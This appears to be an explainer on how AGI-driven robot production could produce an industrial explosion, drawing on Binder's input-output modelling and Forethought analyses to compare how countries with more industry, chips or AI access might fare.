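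In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker following instructions through a headset could install a machine that previously required a specialist. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Their estimate depends partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones. The researcher David Manheim objected that they assumed too small a gap, so the gain could be much larger.

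Robots then replace the workers, and robot-run factories make more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, this stock of machines could double about once a year. In the last stage, tiny machines assemble products at the scale of atoms and copy themselves in days or weeks. The estimate of days or weeks relies on comparisons with living things and on past falls in production costs as industries gained experience, so it is much more speculative than the others.

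Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast the economy could grow in the robot stage if it reinvested everything it could and machines did all the work. The calculation uses official US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. It also uses companion tables that list each industry's buildings and equipment.

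If robots did the work, output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. Today's economy cannot grow this fast because new factories would have no workers. The robots need not be expensive. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

Binder's calculation uses 2017 production methods and assumes no new inventions, which makes it cautious in one respect. But it assumes that AGI can operate robots well enough to replace human workers throughout industry. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, from the series behind Binder's article, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best. A forum user who reposted the podcast interview by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is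 possible but says very little about how likely it is.

### What existing industry adds

Existing factories matter most while AI still directs human workers, because those workers need machines. Skilled workers may matter less than they do now. If AI can supply a toolmaker's knowledge, a country with many toolmakers loses part of its advantage over one with many willing beginners, though manual skill that takes practice would keep its value. Binder expects the boom to draw more people into factories at first, and the prices of physical goods to rise as investors compete for machinery.

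The robot stage needs far more robots than any country has. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the change from today's American economy, and the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. China's 2 million factory robots are a tenth of that, and most of them have fixed jobs. A country's ability to make robots matters more than the number it already has. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the world produced about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that output doubles only every eight years. If demand surged as it does in wartime, output could double every 10 to 16 months. Countries that already make motors, gearboxes and machine tools could respond to such a surge soonest.

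In Binder's model, the kind of industry a country has could also matter. The American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to grow rapidly, so it must first change what it makes. Binder uses energy production to represent the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and energy production is slow to expand.

| How factories run | Energy output doubles | Reaches four times | Reaches eight times |
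|---|---|---|---|
| Present working hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These figures leave out construction time. With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years even when factories never close.

The first doubling is the slowest. If the economy already had the best mix of industries, energy output would double in about 1.3 years at present working hours, or one year around the clock. Starting with that mix would therefore save up to three years at present hours and about a year and a half around the clock. No country has it, but China's economy, with its large machinery, metals and construction industries, is probably closer to it than the American economy. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* identifies energy production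 as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

Existing industry would give a country little advantage once machines could copy themselves in days. A country with five times as many machines as its rival is 2.3 doublings ahead, which is more than two years if machines double once a year but only 16 days if they double every week.

### Rebuilding industry somewhere else

AGI might let a country with little industry build its own. In the production example, X needs the same 2.3 doublings to reach Y's industrial capacity. If X started with an economy like the American one and worked at present hours, Binder's model implies that this would take six to seven years. But if Y also had AGI and its industry grew at the same rate, Y would keep its fivefold advantage in machines.

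X could catch up by starting earlier. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start multiplies production by four. Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average, and a seven-month head start would multiply production by only about 1.5. That would not offset Y's fivefold advantage, or even China's twofold advantage in electricity.

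This comparison assumes that the follower's AGI is good enough for its factories to grow as fast as the leader's. If AI is improving very quickly by then, seven months could be a large technological gap. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. The commenter concedes that a blockade might work if starting a robot economy takes a large manufacturing base. Nobody knows how large that base must be, but the chip industry's reliance on many specialised suppliers in different countries suggests that it would be large at first.

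Growth could also speed up as an economy gets bigger, and then size matters more. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with a formula in which Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k determines how strongly growth accelerates:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

With k at 0.1, a country that starts at 2 reaches 10 after four years, while a country that starts at 1 reaches only about 1.7, so the larger country's lead grows from twofold to sixfold. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. It also treats each country as isolated. If countries trade, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

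### Factories built for human hands

Today's machines may not suit an economy run by AGI. Many production lines are designed the way they are because people have to work on them by hand. Binder expects future designers to mount tools directly on robotic arms, just as AI coding agents do not type on keyboards. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* calculates that production could grow faster if builders left out everything that exists only for human workers and used cheaper machines that wear out sooner. An existing factory with canteens, wide aisles and equipment meant to last thirty years would then be worth less than it looks.

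Converting old assets would not help much either. Binder modelled an economy that could take apart any of its roughly $50 trillion in buildings and equipment and use the parts elsewhere. Even if nothing was lost in conversion, this brought the doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. Much of the stock is housing and similar assets that are no use for making machines, and people still need what most of the rest produces.

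This objection is stronger for some parts of an industrial base than for others. An assembly line for one model of phone may have little value, but steelworks, power stations and general-purpose machine tools can serve almost any kind of production. Machine tools are especially useful because they make the parts for other machines, and Binder expects them to be scarce at first. Germany and Japan make many of the most precise ones, so they could be better placed than you would expect from their numbers of robots.

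### If the owner refuses access

A large industrial base is worth much less without AGI. The table below shows country Y's output at different levels of AI ability, with its industrial capacity fixed at 5.

| Country Y's AI ability | r = −1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AGI) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Country X, for comparison | 1.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

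Without AGI, Y produces less than X in every column. When industry and AI are complements (r = −1), refusing Y access to AGI hurts it badly, but Y needs only a little AGI to overtake X. It needs much more when industry and AI are better substitutes.

Governments have already shown that they can suddenly cut off access to AI models. In 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the United States placed export controls on it because someone had found a way around its safeguards. The shutdown was temporary, but according to Rhodium Group it affected all users and made foreign governments more worried about relying on closed American models. A factory that relied on such a model for production planning would have had to stop or go back to its old methods.

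Refusing access would also be expensive for the owner. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, expects the United States to have plenty of AI labour but a minority of the world's factories and workers. American AI companies would therefore earn most by selling abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI instructs workers in Germany, who use existing German machines to build robots. Those robots are then in Germany and can build the next generation there, so Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI.

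If one company controlled AGI, it could charge those German factories so much that it kept most of the gain. If several companies competed to supply it, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gain. American companies could also use their profits to buy the factories, and much of the income from production in Germany would then go to Americans.

An industrial country can refuse access too. Rhodium Group warns that China could hold back American robot production by restricting magnets, batteries and raw materials. In the production example, this would lower X's industrial capacity, which is the input X has least of. Davidson likewise thinks a leading country that stopped trading would take a large short-term loss, because no country makes everything it needs. It might still accept the loss if its economy was doubling every year and it expected to recover quickly. But he doubts that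 the United States would be coordinated enough to block technology sales to everyone. An alliance that excluded authoritarian countries seems more likely to him, and export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction.

### Using AGI that somebody else built

A country that did not build AGI could get it by using open models, renting access or distilling a stronger model. Open models are the most secure option because, as Rhodium Group notes, nobody can revoke access to weights that a company has downloaded and runs on its own computers. Open models also benefit industrial companies outside China, and the American company Airbnb already uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

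Developers might not publish a model as valuable as AGI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, says that leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to stop releasing their models. But it mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would hurt German or Korean manufacturers that depended on new Chinese releases, although they could keep using the old ones.

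A manufacturer that rents AI can use the newest model without its own data centre, but the supplier can raise the price or end the service. Distillation reduces this dependence because the follower ends up with its own model. It works only while the leader sells access to its best model. If the leader kept that model for itself and sold only a weaker one, followers would have less to copy. Davidson adds that even a little information can help followers, since OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

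A country also needs enough chips to run whatever model it obtains. A country with the same AGI as the leader but a fifth as many chips can run only a fifth as many copies. In the production example, Y's AI ability would then be about 2, compared with X's 10. Y would still produce more than X at r = −1, but less at r = 0.5. Scarce chips could therefore limit China's use of AGI as well as its chances of building it.

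By the same reasoning, an industrial country should care about more than its factories. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win industrial dominance. China would be the obvious candidate, and would need an AGI it could keep using even if relations with the builder broke down. Germany, Japan and South Korea, as American allies, are more likely to be allowed to rent the best models, but may find it harder to negotiate a price that leaves them a good share of what their factories earn.
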